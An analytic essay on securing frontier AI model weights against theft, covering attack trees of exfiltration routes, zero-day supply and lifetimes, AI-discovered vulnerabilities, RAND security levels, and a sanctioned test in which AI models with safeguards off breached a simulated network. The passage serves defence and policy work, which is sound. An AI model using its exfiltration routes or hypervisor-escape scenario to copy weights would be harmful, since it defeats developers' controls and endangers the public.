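Cathedral had first spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese report based on The Washington Post's coverage. Anthropic was therefore better protected against a direct attack than against one through its suppliers. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report for the Post and thought Anthropic could have managed those suppliers better.

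Neither side has named the flaws. Anthropic kept the affected software switched off until the vendor confirmed a fix, which suggests that at least one flaw had no patch when the agents used it. It may well have been a zero-day, but nobody has confirmed that.

An intruder in a company's business systems must still reach the machines that hold the weights. Business systems can help the intruder plan that step, since they show who works on what and may contain credentials. In a survey RAND cites, 62 per cent of employees said they had shared passwords by text message or email.

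Prosecutors allege that an OpenAI engineer, whom US authorities arrested on 9 October, hid an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room he had no authority to enter. The case does not involve a software flaw. OpenAI staff found the recorder around 30 September and a similar device in a bag on 5 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026). ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that officials say the aim was to capture sensitive conversations about OpenAI's technology.

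A court has yet to decide whether these allegations are true. A recorder in a meeting room is a poor way to steal weights, but it could pick up research ideas or discussions of how the company protects its systems.

### An attack tree

Security engineers often organise routes like these in an attack tree, with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways to reach it branching out below. Some branches are alternatives, while others consist of steps that must all succeed.

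Consider a hypothetical developer that keeps its encrypted weights in a storage bucket, which is a container for files in a cloud service. It trains models on a cluster of machines and serves the finished model through a public API. The attacker wants a readable copy of the weights outside the developer's systems. These are some of the branches:

| Target | Way in | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
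| Storage bucket | Log in as someone who can read both the file and its key | A credential |
| Storage bucket | Find a backup that somebody left unencrypted and open to outsiders | A misconfiguration |
| Storage bucket | Break into the cloud provider's storage and key services | Zero-days, most likely |
| Training cluster | Persuade a researcher to copy a checkpoint | An insider |
| Training cluster | Enter through an administration console with no password | A misconfiguration |
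| Training cluster | Get a malicious package into the software the cluster installs | Control of an outside package |
| Training cluster | Log in with a low-privilege account and take over the machine through its GPU driver | A credential and a zero-day |
| Public API | Get from the gateway to the host and run code inside the serving engine | Zero-days, probably more than one |
| Public API | Log in to the host as an engineer who maintains it | A credential |

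Six of the nine branches need no zero-day. One of them relies on an open console, and RAND notes that hundreds of organisations, including Tesla, have left such consoles on the internet without a password. In the other three branches, an attacker could use a known flaw instead of a zero-day if the developer or its cloud provider had been slow to install the patch. The table leaves out model extraction and distillation because they yield part of a model or an imitation of it. It also leaves out a step that all nine branches share, in which the attacker must move terabytes of data out of the system without being stopped.

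Drawing the tree helps a developer notice when a single compromise would defeat two defences. An attacker needs both the file and the key to read the bucket. If the attacker has a 20 per cent chance of getting each, and the chances are independent, the chance of getting both is 4 per cent. If one administrator's account can reach both, the attacker needs only that account, and the chance returns to 20 per cent.

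Only some credentials lead to the weights. The Mythos group had a working login, but the table omits logins of that kind because they only let the holder ask the model questions. The maintenance engineer's login is far more dangerous because it can lead to the weights, and the developer should issue very few of them.

Routes that don't need zero-days take the least effort for an attacker, so a developer should deal with them first. The developer can require physical security keys for every login, scan for publicly accessible consoles and storage buckets, install only packages it has checked, and require two people to approve any access to the weights. These measures are well understood, but none is perfect, and insiders remain difficult to stop.

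Each of these measures also relies on software that may have flaws. Requiring two people to approve every release of the decryption key stops a corrupt researcher from getting it alone, but an attacker with a zero-day in the approval software may not need either person's consent. Similarly, an attacker with a zero-day in the login system may not need a stolen credential. Several branches that the table marks as needing a credential or an insider are open to such attackers without one.

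## Zero-day exploits: supply, lifetime and the effect of AI

The risk that zero-days pose to a developer depends on how many of them attackers hold, how long each one keeps working and what it costs. Outsiders have only partial evidence on these questions, and much of it predates 2026, when AI models began finding thousands of flaws.

### Zero-days and other unfixed flaws

Not every unfixed flaw is a zero-day. If the vendor knows about a flaw but has not finished the patch, users who hear of it can switch off the affected feature or isolate the machine. If the patch exists but many users have not installed it, security engineers call the flaw an n-day, where n is the number of days since it became public. An n-day can be easier to attack than a zero-day because anyone can compare the software before and after the patch to see what the vendor changed. Installing updates promptly protects against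 n-days but not against zero-days, which require defences that work even when the defender doesn't know about the flaw.

The two main sources of data define a zero-day more loosely, and their definitions can include a flaw the vendor already knows about. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study, includes any flaw that has no public patch. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), the annual review from Google's threat intelligence group, includes flaws that attackers exploited before a patch was public. RAND studied one group's secret collection, while Google counts detected attacks.

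### From discovery to patch

A flaw may go unnoticed in a program for decades. It becomes a zero-day when someone finds it. The finder can report it to the vendor, or write an exploit and use, sell or store it. The flaw stops being a zero-day when the vendor learns of it, perhaps from another researcher or a victim of an attack, and releases a patch. It is then an n-day until users have updated.

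Attacks on Oracle's E-Business Suite software followed this course in 2025. According to Charrier and colleagues, criminals were exploiting a zero-day in it by 9 August, weeks before a patch existed, and there was suspicious activity as early as 10 July. In late September, executives at many companies received emails from someone who claimed to have stolen their data. The case came to light partly because extortionists have to reveal themselves to get paid.

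### How long zero-days last

Ablon and Bogart got their data from a private group of vulnerability researchers, which they call BUSBY to protect its identity. Some members had worked for nation-states, and the exploits targeted Microsoft and Linux platforms and products from Mozilla, Google and Adobe, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. The collection held more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016, and over half of the flaws they used were still unknown to the public. This makes the data unusually valuable, because research based on published flaws leaves out those that are still secret.

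Many of the zero-days in Ablon and Bogart's data were still secret when the data ended, so averaging only the completed lifetimes would have given too short a figure. They therefore used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. The estimated average life expectancy was 6.9 years after discovery. About a quarter of zero-days did not last 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. They found no characteristic that predicted whether a flaw would be long-lived.

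Other people rarely found the same flaws. Outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of a given stockpile in a year, so a group with 100 zero-days could expect to lose about six. CyberScoop reports a rate of 0.87 per cent over 90 days, the traditional deadline for a vendor to fix a reported flaw, and 40 per cent over the full 14 years.

These rates probably understate rediscovery, because they include only flaws that the second finder disclosed. If two intelligence agencies had secretly held the same flaw for ten years, the data would show no overlap. BUSBY was also a single group, and it may have preferred flaws that it expected to last.

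RAND's later research on military cyber weapons used public vulnerability records and found shorter lifetimes. Flaws lasted an average of 1,115 days in business IT infrastructure and 1,078 days in other IT infrastructure, both longer than in other categories of software. Public records omit flaws that are still secret, which lowers these averages. Even so, about three years would give an attacker plenty of time to use a flaw in the kind of system that holds weights.

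### Zero-days seen in use

Google's group counted 90 zero-days exploited in 2025, after 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. These counts are minimums, and the true numbers are probably higher, because a flaw is counted only if someone notices the attack and discloses the flaw. The group has already raised the totals from its previous review, which were 75 for 2024 and 98 for 2023 (ThaiCERT, *Researchers Reveal 75 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Exploited in 2024*, 2025).

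Attacks on routers, firewalls and other devices at the edge of a network are especially hard to detect, because most of these devices lack the monitoring software that companies install on laptops and servers. Charrier and colleagues therefore suspect that their count of 14 zero-days in such devices in 2025 is too low. They also think attackers have become better at concealing attacks on browsers, which would partly explain why fewer are detected.

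Google could attribute 42 of the 90 zero-days exploited in 2025, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows*. It linked 18 to commercial surveillance vendors, which sell spying tools. Charrier and colleagues linked at least ten to Chinese state espionage groups and nine to financially motivated groups.

For a developer guarding weights, the targets matter as well as the total. Business technology accounted for a record 43 of the 90 zero-days, and 21 of those were in security and networking products, which companies often buy to protect their other systems. Attackers also exploited flaws in software libraries for two kinds of phone GPU, and accelerators in data centres depend on similar software.

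Attackers sometimes steal material that helps them find new zero-days. In a 2025 campaign that Google links to Chinese spies, intruders targeted technology companies' intellectual property, possibly including source code. Anyone with a vendor's source code can search it for flaws that affect all of the vendor's customers.

### Prices

Labour accounts for only a small part of a zero-day's price. In the BUSBY data, the median time to turn a known flaw into a working exploit was 22 days. At a hypothetical rate of $1,500 a day, that work would cost $33,000, while RAND's example price for a Chrome exploit is $500,000. The price also covers searches that found nothing, but Ablon and Bogart attribute most of it to the exploit's value to a buyer and to short supply. They concluded that any serious attacker can probably get an affordable zero-day for almost any target.

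Published price lists are a poor guide to what buyers pay. One research firm told RAND that it charged three to five times the prices on the 2016 list of Zerodium, a company that buys exploits (reproduced in blkstone, 2017, *RAND Zero Days Thousands of Nights*). Part of the difference may be a dealer's margin, since Zerodium listed what it would pay researchers. These figures are about ten years old, and nobody publishes a reliable series of actual sales.

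### How states build up a supply

If a state adds zero-days to its stockpile at a steady rate, the stockpile levels off at the number added each year multiplied by their average life in years. For example, an agency that added a hypothetical 20 a year would eventually hold about 138 if they lasted 6.9 years on average. A long average life therefore lets even a modest research team build up a large stockpile.

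The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to decide whether to tell a vendor about a flaw or keep it secret. In slides for a talk on the RAND study, Ablon lists the interests to weigh, including defence, intelligence and law enforcement, commerce, and relations with other countries. The main risk in keeping a flaw secret is that somebody else will find it and use it against the people the government is supposed to protect. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* observes that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws live long enough, officials acting in good faith would rarely vote to disclose. By the same reasoning, they should disclose more if AI makes rediscovery common.

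China's rules give its government early notice of flaws that other people find. Since September 2021, companies that supply network products in China have had to report vulnerabilities to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of them. Few vendors can finish a patch that quickly. Until a flaw is public, the rules also restrict what researchers may tell foreigners other than the product's maker.

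An intelligence service that saw these reports would receive a steady supply of flaws without searching for them, although most would be useful only until they were patched. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Chinese spies use them. Google attributed 12 zero-days to Chinese state-linked groups in 2023, five in 2024 and at least ten in 2025, with no clear trend. Charrier and colleagues think these groups have become better at sharing exploits, so a flaw that one team obtains may soon be available to several.

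### What AI models have found

In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in open-source libraries with little or no prompting, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). Two months later the company launched Project Glasswing, which lets organisations that build or maintain important software use a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, so they can fix flaws before attackers find them.

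Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days within a few weeks, nearly all without human guidance, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Another, in the widely used video program FFmpeg, was 16 years old and lay in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. These ages show that flaws can survive decades of testing, but they are not comparable with RAND's 6.9 years, because they count from when a programmer wrote the flaw and RAND's figure counts from when somebody found it.

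Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, which many companies depend on. Its first progress update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that by 22 May the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of the serious ones and found that 1,587 (90.6 per cent) were real and 1,094 (62.4 per cent) deserved a high or critical rating. Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, of which 75 had been patched.

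Anthropic keeps a public dashboard of the open-source work. Coopersmith (2026) copied the dashboard's first figures to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the current version (Anthropic, 2026) runs to 2 November. The figures cover flaws of every severity.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
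| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled, but the number without one tripled. In May Anthropic could reasonably say that most maintainers were still within the usual 90 days. That explanation has weakened more than five months later, because even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, they would cover only 39 per cent of those reports.

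The real share of reported flaws that have been patched may be somewhat higher. Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release without an announcement, and it has since removed duplicates from its totals. It also sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an outside check, so some of them describe flaws that don't exist.

By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 94.2 per cent of them, but 83 per cent of all candidates remained unreviewed. The confirmed flaws include some already reported and some that maintainers do not intend to fix, for example because attackers cannot normally reach the affected code.

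Glasswing's partners have found far more flaws in their own software. *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Anthropic put their total at 129,000 or more verified flaws between April and July. Outsiders cannot check this number, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix their products without publishing each flaw.

Some of the published flaws are in software that data centres use to keep programs apart. Anthropic's list includes flaws in Firecracker, which runs small virtual machines; in runc, which runs containers; and in the Linux kernel. Operators can patch such flaws once fixes exist, but an attacker who had found a flaw first could have crossed a boundary that many cloud systems rely on.

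### How much the findings are worth

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is the most detailed criticism of the project. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about 0.5 per cent of those published this year. It knew of only two that attackers had exploited.

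VulnCheck counts 217 repairs rather than 629. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), 217 is the number of individual findings marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while 629 also includes patches from maintainers who never replied to the report. The larger figure is the better measure of how many flaws have been repaired.

Duplicates jumped from two in September to 1,670 in November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a repeat of one of its own findings, so the jump is not evidence of rediscovery, although VulnCheck took it as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first.

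The criticism is stronger on the burden for maintainers. The curl project, whose data-transfer tool is built into a great deal of other software, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess the other nine. Since late October it has handled reports of low and medium severity in public, because it receives so many from all sources. KIberblick also cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5 per cent of flaws high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way.

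The small share of flaws that were exploited is harder to interpret. Defenders found these flaws first and could often patch them before publication, so a low share may mean that the project is working. Some attacks also go undetected. The two known cases are weak evidence that AI-found flaws are useless to attackers, but they are a reason not to assume that every flaw found can be used in an attack.

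There is less evidence from other developers. According to an earlier analysis by VulnCheck, the security company AISLE found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, well before Anthropic reported it. KIberblick, which runs a small AI scanning project and checks every finding before reporting it, has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80 per cent of them. So careful checking seems to help with patching, but it is also the step that limits Anthropic's output.

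Public records show the effect across the industry. In *Disclosed CVEs*, Emberson (2026) counted about 1,300 high- and critical-severity flaws that notable organisations disclosed in June 2026, roughly three and a half times the highest monthly figure before Mythos.

### Whether defenders can use up the supply

AI could favor defenders, because a given version of a program contains a finite number of flaws. Each patch removes a flaw for every attacker, including a state that has kept it secret for years. If defenders get the best models first and search thoroughly, attackers should find fewer and fewer flaws, and their stockpiles should shrink. Anthropic expects important code to become far better hardened.

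Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. A well-staffed vendor can evidently fix many flaws quickly, but the search with the earlier model had missed most of them. An attacker with a better model than the defenders have might likewise find flaws that Mythos missed.

Vendors also introduce new flaws as they add code. The Hacker News cites research by the security company Veracode in which roughly 44 per cent of AI coding tasks introduced a security risk, and warns that AI-written patches can do the same. Proofs that software lacks certain flaws could keep those flaws out of the code they cover, but not out of everything a data centre runs.

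On the pessimistic view, attackers gain more than defenders because finding flaws has become much faster than repairing them. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. Users then need time to install each patch, while an attacker needs only one flaw that works on the day of the attack.

Defenders' lists of unrepaired flaws are also a danger. In May, Anthropic knew of 827 confirmed serious flaws that it had not yet reported to maintainers. Anyone who stole that list would have had a supply of zero-days without needing an AI model.

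More attackers are also likely to get capable models. In May, Anthropic said it expected many companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview soon, and that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent their misuse. By October, it had reported a test of 50 cyber tasks in which its safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt for users outside its programme for vetted security professionals. With the safeguards off, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 34 of the tasks. These safeguards would not stop someone who had stolen the weights or was running a comparable open-weight model.

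Attackers could offset the shorter zero-day lives that the hopeful view relies on by finding more zero-days, as the pessimistic view expects. Under the stockpile formula, if the average life fell from 6.9 years to one, the stockpile of the agency that adds 20 zero-days a year would fall from 138 to 20. The agency could restore the old level by finding about seven times as many each year. Several Glasswing partners have reported that their own rate of finding bugs rose more than tenfold, and an agency with a similar model might manage the same, at least while flaws remain easy to find.

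The pessimistic view fits the evidence from open-source software better at the end of 2026, because the backlog is still growing. The hopeful view may already describe a few products with large security teams. Most systems that hold weights combine both kinds of software, and an attacker can attack the weaker part.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of publishing high- and critical-severity flaws 30 days after reporting them, down from 90, for reports made from 1 January 2027. The target is seven days if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. Shorter deadlines make sense if other people are likely to find the same flaws within weeks. But if a maintainer misses the deadline, the flaw will become public without a patch.

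### Data that would decide the question

The most useful evidence would be a new measurement of rediscovery, since RAND's data end in 2016. Suppose two teams search the same program separately. One finds 200 flaws, the other finds 150, and 30 are the same. If the searches are independent and every flaw is equally easy to find, the program has about 200 × 150 ÷ 30 = 1,000 flaws. Together the teams have found 320, which leaves about 680. Ecologists estimate animal populations similarly. But similar AI models will tend to find the same flaws, which would increase the overlap and make the estimate of remaining flaws too low. The comparison should therefore include human researchers and models from several developers.

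Repeated scans would also help show whether the supply of serious flaws in a program is running out. It would be if vendors patched everything one model found and a stronger model then found almost nothing serious. If each new model kept finding serious flaws at a similar rate, that would suggest the supply was not running out. Vendors would have to publish results by version and severity, and count flaws in new code separately from those in old code.

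Two important measures for defenders are the time from discovery to patch and the time from patch to installation. Anthropic's dashboard partly covers the first and doesn't measure the second. Investigators could also record whether a defender already knew about a newly exploited zero-day when the attack began. If defenders often did, patching faster would help more than searching for more vulnerabilities.

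Prices would also be evidence of supply. Scarcer exploits should cost more, so falling prices for exploits against well-defended software would suggest that attackers have plenty. Brokers and governments have the best data on sales and stockpiles but little reason to publish it.

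## The argument for assuming that attackers hold zero-days

Outsiders cannot count the zero-days an intelligence service holds, and AI's effect on the supply is still disputed. Developers have to decide what to build despite this uncertainty, and RAND recommends that they design their systems as if attackers already had zero-day exploits.

### Two versions of the assumption

The weak version of the assumption applies at SL3, the level meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders. RAND writes that a developer at this level "must assume" that attackers have unexpected access or capabilities. They might be insiders, have zero-days, or have studied the system for longer than the people who built it. RAND expects these attackers to have zero-days only occasionally.

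The strong version of the assumption applies to SL4 and SL5, the levels meant to stop states. At both levels, the attacker is assumed to hold many zero-days at once, along with techniques that may be years ahead of public knowledge. At SL5 the attacker can also produce new zero-days quickly, so fixing any one flaw gains the defender little time.

The experts' scores fit this division, since they thought a ready supply of zero-days far more feasible for states than for crime syndicates.

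Under either version of the assumption, a developer decides that the weights should stay safe even if attackers have an exploit for a particular product, such as its firewall. It doesn't have to believe that such an exploit exists.

### Two zero-days or fifty

RAND argues that a large enough difference in the number of zero-days an attacker holds changes the kind of defence a developer needs. In its example, monitoring software and a modest number of layered defences can stop an attacker with 2 zero-days, but an attacker with 50 can undermine or overcome them.

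Suppose there are 200 products worth attacking, and a developer's system exposes 20 of them. If an attacker has zero-days in two products chosen at random, there is a 19 per cent chance that at least one is among those 20. An attacker with zero-days in 50 random products can expect five to be among them. Real attackers do better than this because they choose which products to search for vulnerabilities.

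An attacker with five usable flaws can plan a whole operation, using one to get in, another to reach the next machine, and a third to switch off or mislead the monitoring software. Monitoring software is a realistic target because attackers often exploit zero-days in security products. A larger stock also makes the attacker bolder, because a victim who discovers one zero-day removes only 2 per cent of a stock of 50, compared with half of a stock of two.

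The two versions therefore lead to different designs, as RAND's benchmarks show:

| | Weak version (SL3) | Strong version (SL4 and SL5) |
|---|---|---|
| Code that can reach the weights | Offers only simple forms of access and uses as little outside code as possible | Small enough for people to review and test all of it, often by hand |
| Monitoring | Software looks for unusual activity and staff check samples | Hardware also prevents anyone from editing the logs |
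| Enforcement of the most important limits | Largely software | Hardware, because RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose machines at critical points |
| Search for unknown flaws | A highly skilled outside team attacks the system | The developer also employs people who can find new zero-days |
| Independent layers of defence | Two | Four at SL4 and eight at SL5 |

Under both versions, the system needs a smaller attack surface, meaning fewer points where an attacker can interact with it. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd as saying that against a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability". The particular flaw hardly matters, because a persistent attacker who can reach enough complicated software will eventually find one.

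### The argument in four premises

RAND never sets its reasoning out as a formal argument, but it amounts to this:

1. The attackers a developer is planning for hold zero-days or can get them.
2. Nobody can patch a flaw that only the attacker knows about, and attacks that use one are hard to detect.
3. A single successful theft of the weights is irreversible.
4. If the weights are safe only as long as one particular component has no flaws, an attacker with an exploit for that component can take them.

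It follows that no single unknown flaw should be enough to give an attacker the weights. Under the strong version, no small set of unknown flaws should be enough either.

Premises 1 and 4 show only that such a design can fail, and most companies tolerate that risk. An online shop might accept both premises and decide a second layer of defence isn't worth the money, because it can cancel the stolen card numbers and patch the flaw afterwards. Under premises 2 and 3, an AI developer can't rely on these remedies, because it can neither patch the flaw before the attack nor undo the theft later.

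The argument doesn't always apply. Premise 1 depends on the threat model and would be false for a developer that wanted to keep out only amateurs. Premise 3 doesn't hold for a model whose weights the developer has already published, and RAND leaves such models out of its analysis.

Premise 1 is well supported for states, though much of the evidence is old. RAND cites a 2017 *Washington Post* report on Vault 7, a leak of documents about the CIA's hacking tools. The leak showed that the agency had zero-days for phones, desktop operating systems, routers and web browsers at the same time, which is the situation the strong version describes.

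States also get exploits from each other. A Chinese group acquired an American exploit known as EpMe and used it at least four years before anybody discovered it. Working in security does not offer much protection either. In an operation called Triangulation, attackers used four zero-days to spy on the iPhones of employees at Kaspersky, a security software company.

### A fully patched developer

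Suppose a developer installs every critical security update within RAND's SL3 deadlines, which are seven days for production systems and two for personal devices. It runs its model in a virtual machine at a cloud provider. The provider's hypervisor, the software that divides one physical computer into several virtual machines and keeps them apart, has a flaw that only one attacker knows about.

The attacker rents a virtual machine from the developer's cloud provider, and it ends up on the same physical computer as the developer's virtual machine. The exploit gives the attacker control of the hypervisor, which controls every virtual machine on that computer. The attacker can then read the developer's memory as the weights pass through it unencrypted, or take the decryption key.

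The attacker never logs in to the developer's account. The developer's monitoring software runs inside its own virtual machine, so it would probably not detect the attack. An auditor who checked the update records would find no errors. The design still fails, because a single unknown flaw was enough to reach the weights.

One of RAND's SL3 measures would have prevented this attack. It forbids a developer to keep weights, or the keys to them, on machines that it shares with other organisations or uses for less secure applications. An attacker can then no longer get in by renting a virtual machine on the same computer, and must gain access some other way before exploiting the hypervisor flaw.

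The developer should ask the same question about its other components. A flaw in the serving engine, for example, could expose the weights even on a dedicated machine. To protect the weights against such a flaw, the developer needs a defence outside the engine, such as a limit on how much data can leave.

An attacker with many zero-days might have one for the engine and another for whatever software enforces that limit. This is why RAND moves the most important limits into hardware at SL4. At that level, it also calls for trusted execution environments, which are designed to keep data secret even from the hypervisor.

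The developer can run this test without knowing whether any of the flaws exist. For each component, it has to ask what an attacker who controlled that component could reach. The example is plausible, because Anthropic's models have found flaws this year in the virtual-machine software Firecracker.

### Most intrusions need no zero-day

The most common objection to premise 1 is that intruders rarely use zero-days, because stolen passwords and old flaws work well enough. Recent evidence supports this objection. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI agents. The agency said that none of the weaknesses involved was new and that good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

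Three weeks earlier, the agency's annual review had described a surge in flaws that vendors were finding and fixing. The Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand in a month. But *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet observed a matching rise in exploitation.

The objection is right about what a developer should do first, which is to close the routes that need no zero-day.

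How often attackers use each method is a weaker guide to the risk that remains once the common methods are blocked. Suppose that 95 of every 100 serious attempts on a developer use passwords or known flaws, and five use zero-days. If the developer blocks all 95, it has removed most of its risk, but any theft that still happens will come from the other five. Zero-day attempts may also become more common, because a determined attacker who finds the easy routes closed has a reason to use a zero-day.

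The NCSC can also report only the attacks it has seen. The AI tools in these attacks are easy to detect, and the agency warned that later ones may be harder to detect. An intelligence service that had spent years on one target would take much more care to avoid detection.

A week after the NCSC's statement, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test that used Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had built with help from the American security firm SpecterOps. The NCSC had helped to review the design. Earlier test networks of this kind contained a deliberate way in, but Zero Energy had stronger defences and, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), no planted route.

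The models started on a machine with network access but no account on the company's systems. Their goal was to gain administrative control of the research network, and they had no human help. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives the median time and cost of a success:

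| Model | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 hours | $429 |

Both fit easily within the several days and $1,000 that RAND allows for amateurs, who make up OC1, its lowest class of attacker. An amateur could not have got this result just by paying for access to the models, because AISI had switched off their safeguards. But amateurs look less harmless if they can get a similar model without safeguards.

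The test does not prove that the models can find zero-days whenever they need them. The models devised new techniques and built their own tools, but the systems they attacked had no patches from September 2026 onwards, so some of the flaws may already have been public. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects passwords. The network was small and had no real users, and all of it was on-premises, which is unusual today.

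One of the test's shortcomings illustrates premise 4. AISI had meant the models to break into the network's outward-facing machines first, but a mistake in the router's configuration let them pretend to be inside already, so they could skip that stage. Specialists built the network, and a single error they didn't know about removed one of its defences.

NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published on the same day as AISI's results, warns that progress in frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The warning is compatible with NCSC's advice from the week before. Good practice still stops most attackers, but an organisation that relies on it alone has less room for error.

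### Intruders who leave other traces

Premise 2 faces a different challenge. Even if nobody can detect the exploit, the intruder still has to act after getting in, and staff who don't know about the flaw can notice an account behaving oddly or a server suddenly sending out terabytes of data.

This is a good reason to invest in monitoring, which RAND recommends at every level from SL2 upwards. Zero Energy doesn't show how well monitoring would have worked, because the network's machines had automated protection but no people or AI systems were responding to alarms. The faster model typically needed more than 15 hours, so a team on duty would have had plenty of time to notice it.

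Detection protects the weights only if the developer acts before the copy is complete. Over an unrestricted connection of 10 gigabits per second, copying two terabytes takes about 27 minutes, so an alarm read the next morning is too late. Many intruders also avoid triggering alarms. RAND notes that most of the advanced groups it considers stay in their victims' systems for years before anyone finds them.

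So premise 2 is true if it claims only that detection is hard. A developer that could reliably detect and stop intruders within minutes would need fewer other defences. But it would have to be confident that the attacker had no exploit for the monitoring system, and it cannot be confident of that under the strong version.

### Slower research and ageing weights

Another objection is that theft, though irreversible, does not matter enough to justify slowing research to prevent it. The best models overtake each other within months, and free open-weight models follow less than a year behind. A developer might therefore lose more from slower research than from the theft of a model that will soon be out of date.

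Strict security could slow safety research as well as commercial work. RAND acknowledges that many existing ways of working would not meet its SL3 benchmark because they give researchers full access to the weights. These include the use of popular software for debugging and for interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model.

At SL4, engineers have to wait at least 24 hours before a change to the code that controls access to the weights takes effect. The security team can also veto product decisions. RAND doubts that popular machine-learning platforms, with their many dependencies, would pass SL4's review of outside software. Replacing or securing them would take a lot of work.

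Thiergart (2025) warned in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, that the extreme compartmentalisation common in secret government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies. She conceded this even though she co-leads the SL5 Task Force and wants developers to reach the highest security level.

The dispute is over whether security reduces the chance of theft enough to justify slower research. For a rough calculation, suppose a developer is nine months ahead of its rivals and a theft would wipe out the whole lead. Security that slowed its research by 10 per cent would lose it 1.2 months of progress a year. On competitive grounds alone, that security would be worth having if it cut the yearly chance of theft by more than about 13 percentage points. If the slowdown were 2 per cent, a cut of about 3 points would be enough.

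Nobody knows the true figures, but a developer can influence the first. RAND thinks carefully designed interfaces that let researchers work with a model without being able to copy it would greatly reduce the conflict between security and productivity.

The calculation also leaves out harm to the public, which would bear most of the consequences if a thief used a model without its safeguards. A developer that considered only its own lead would therefore spend too little on security, whatever the exact numbers.

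Supporters of strict security sometimes overstate the competitive loss. Gekker and colleagues write that a theft could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". This claim is hard to reconcile with a gap of less than a year between open and closed models. It would be more plausible if the gap widened, for example because developers kept their best models for internal use.

A better reply is that the theft may be repeated. Zero-days and an intruder's hidden access can both remain usable for years, so an attacker who used them to copy this year's model could return for each successor. Each copy would lose value within months, but the attacker would keep replacing it with a newer one.

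Thiergart gives another reason why security would matter even if China catches up. Once AI systems do most AI research, two closely matched countries will have strong reasons to sabotage each other, and a developer may never recover from the resulting delay. This concern is serious, but it is a reason to protect the integrity of the systems, not to keep the weights secret. Some defences serve both purposes, but limiting outgoing data serves only secrecy.

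A rival that cannot steal the weights might instead steal the ideas behind them, which RAND's study of algorithmic insights describes as far harder to contain. Guarding the weights is therefore less useful against a company with enough chips to train its own model. A thief without those chips could make immediate use only of the finished weights, so guarding them remains almost as useful in that case.

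The SL5 Task Force has tried to avoid the choice between speed and security. Its aim, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, is for American developers to be able to activate SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. Developers would start early on whatever takes longest to build, including secure facilities and hardware supply chains, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects to take years. They would put off the measures that slow daily work.

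This plan is sensible, but it depends on someone deciding in time to activate the stricter measures. Activation would take months, and during that time the developer's most valuable model would still be on less secure systems, where an attacker who already had access could copy it.

### Where the assumption stops

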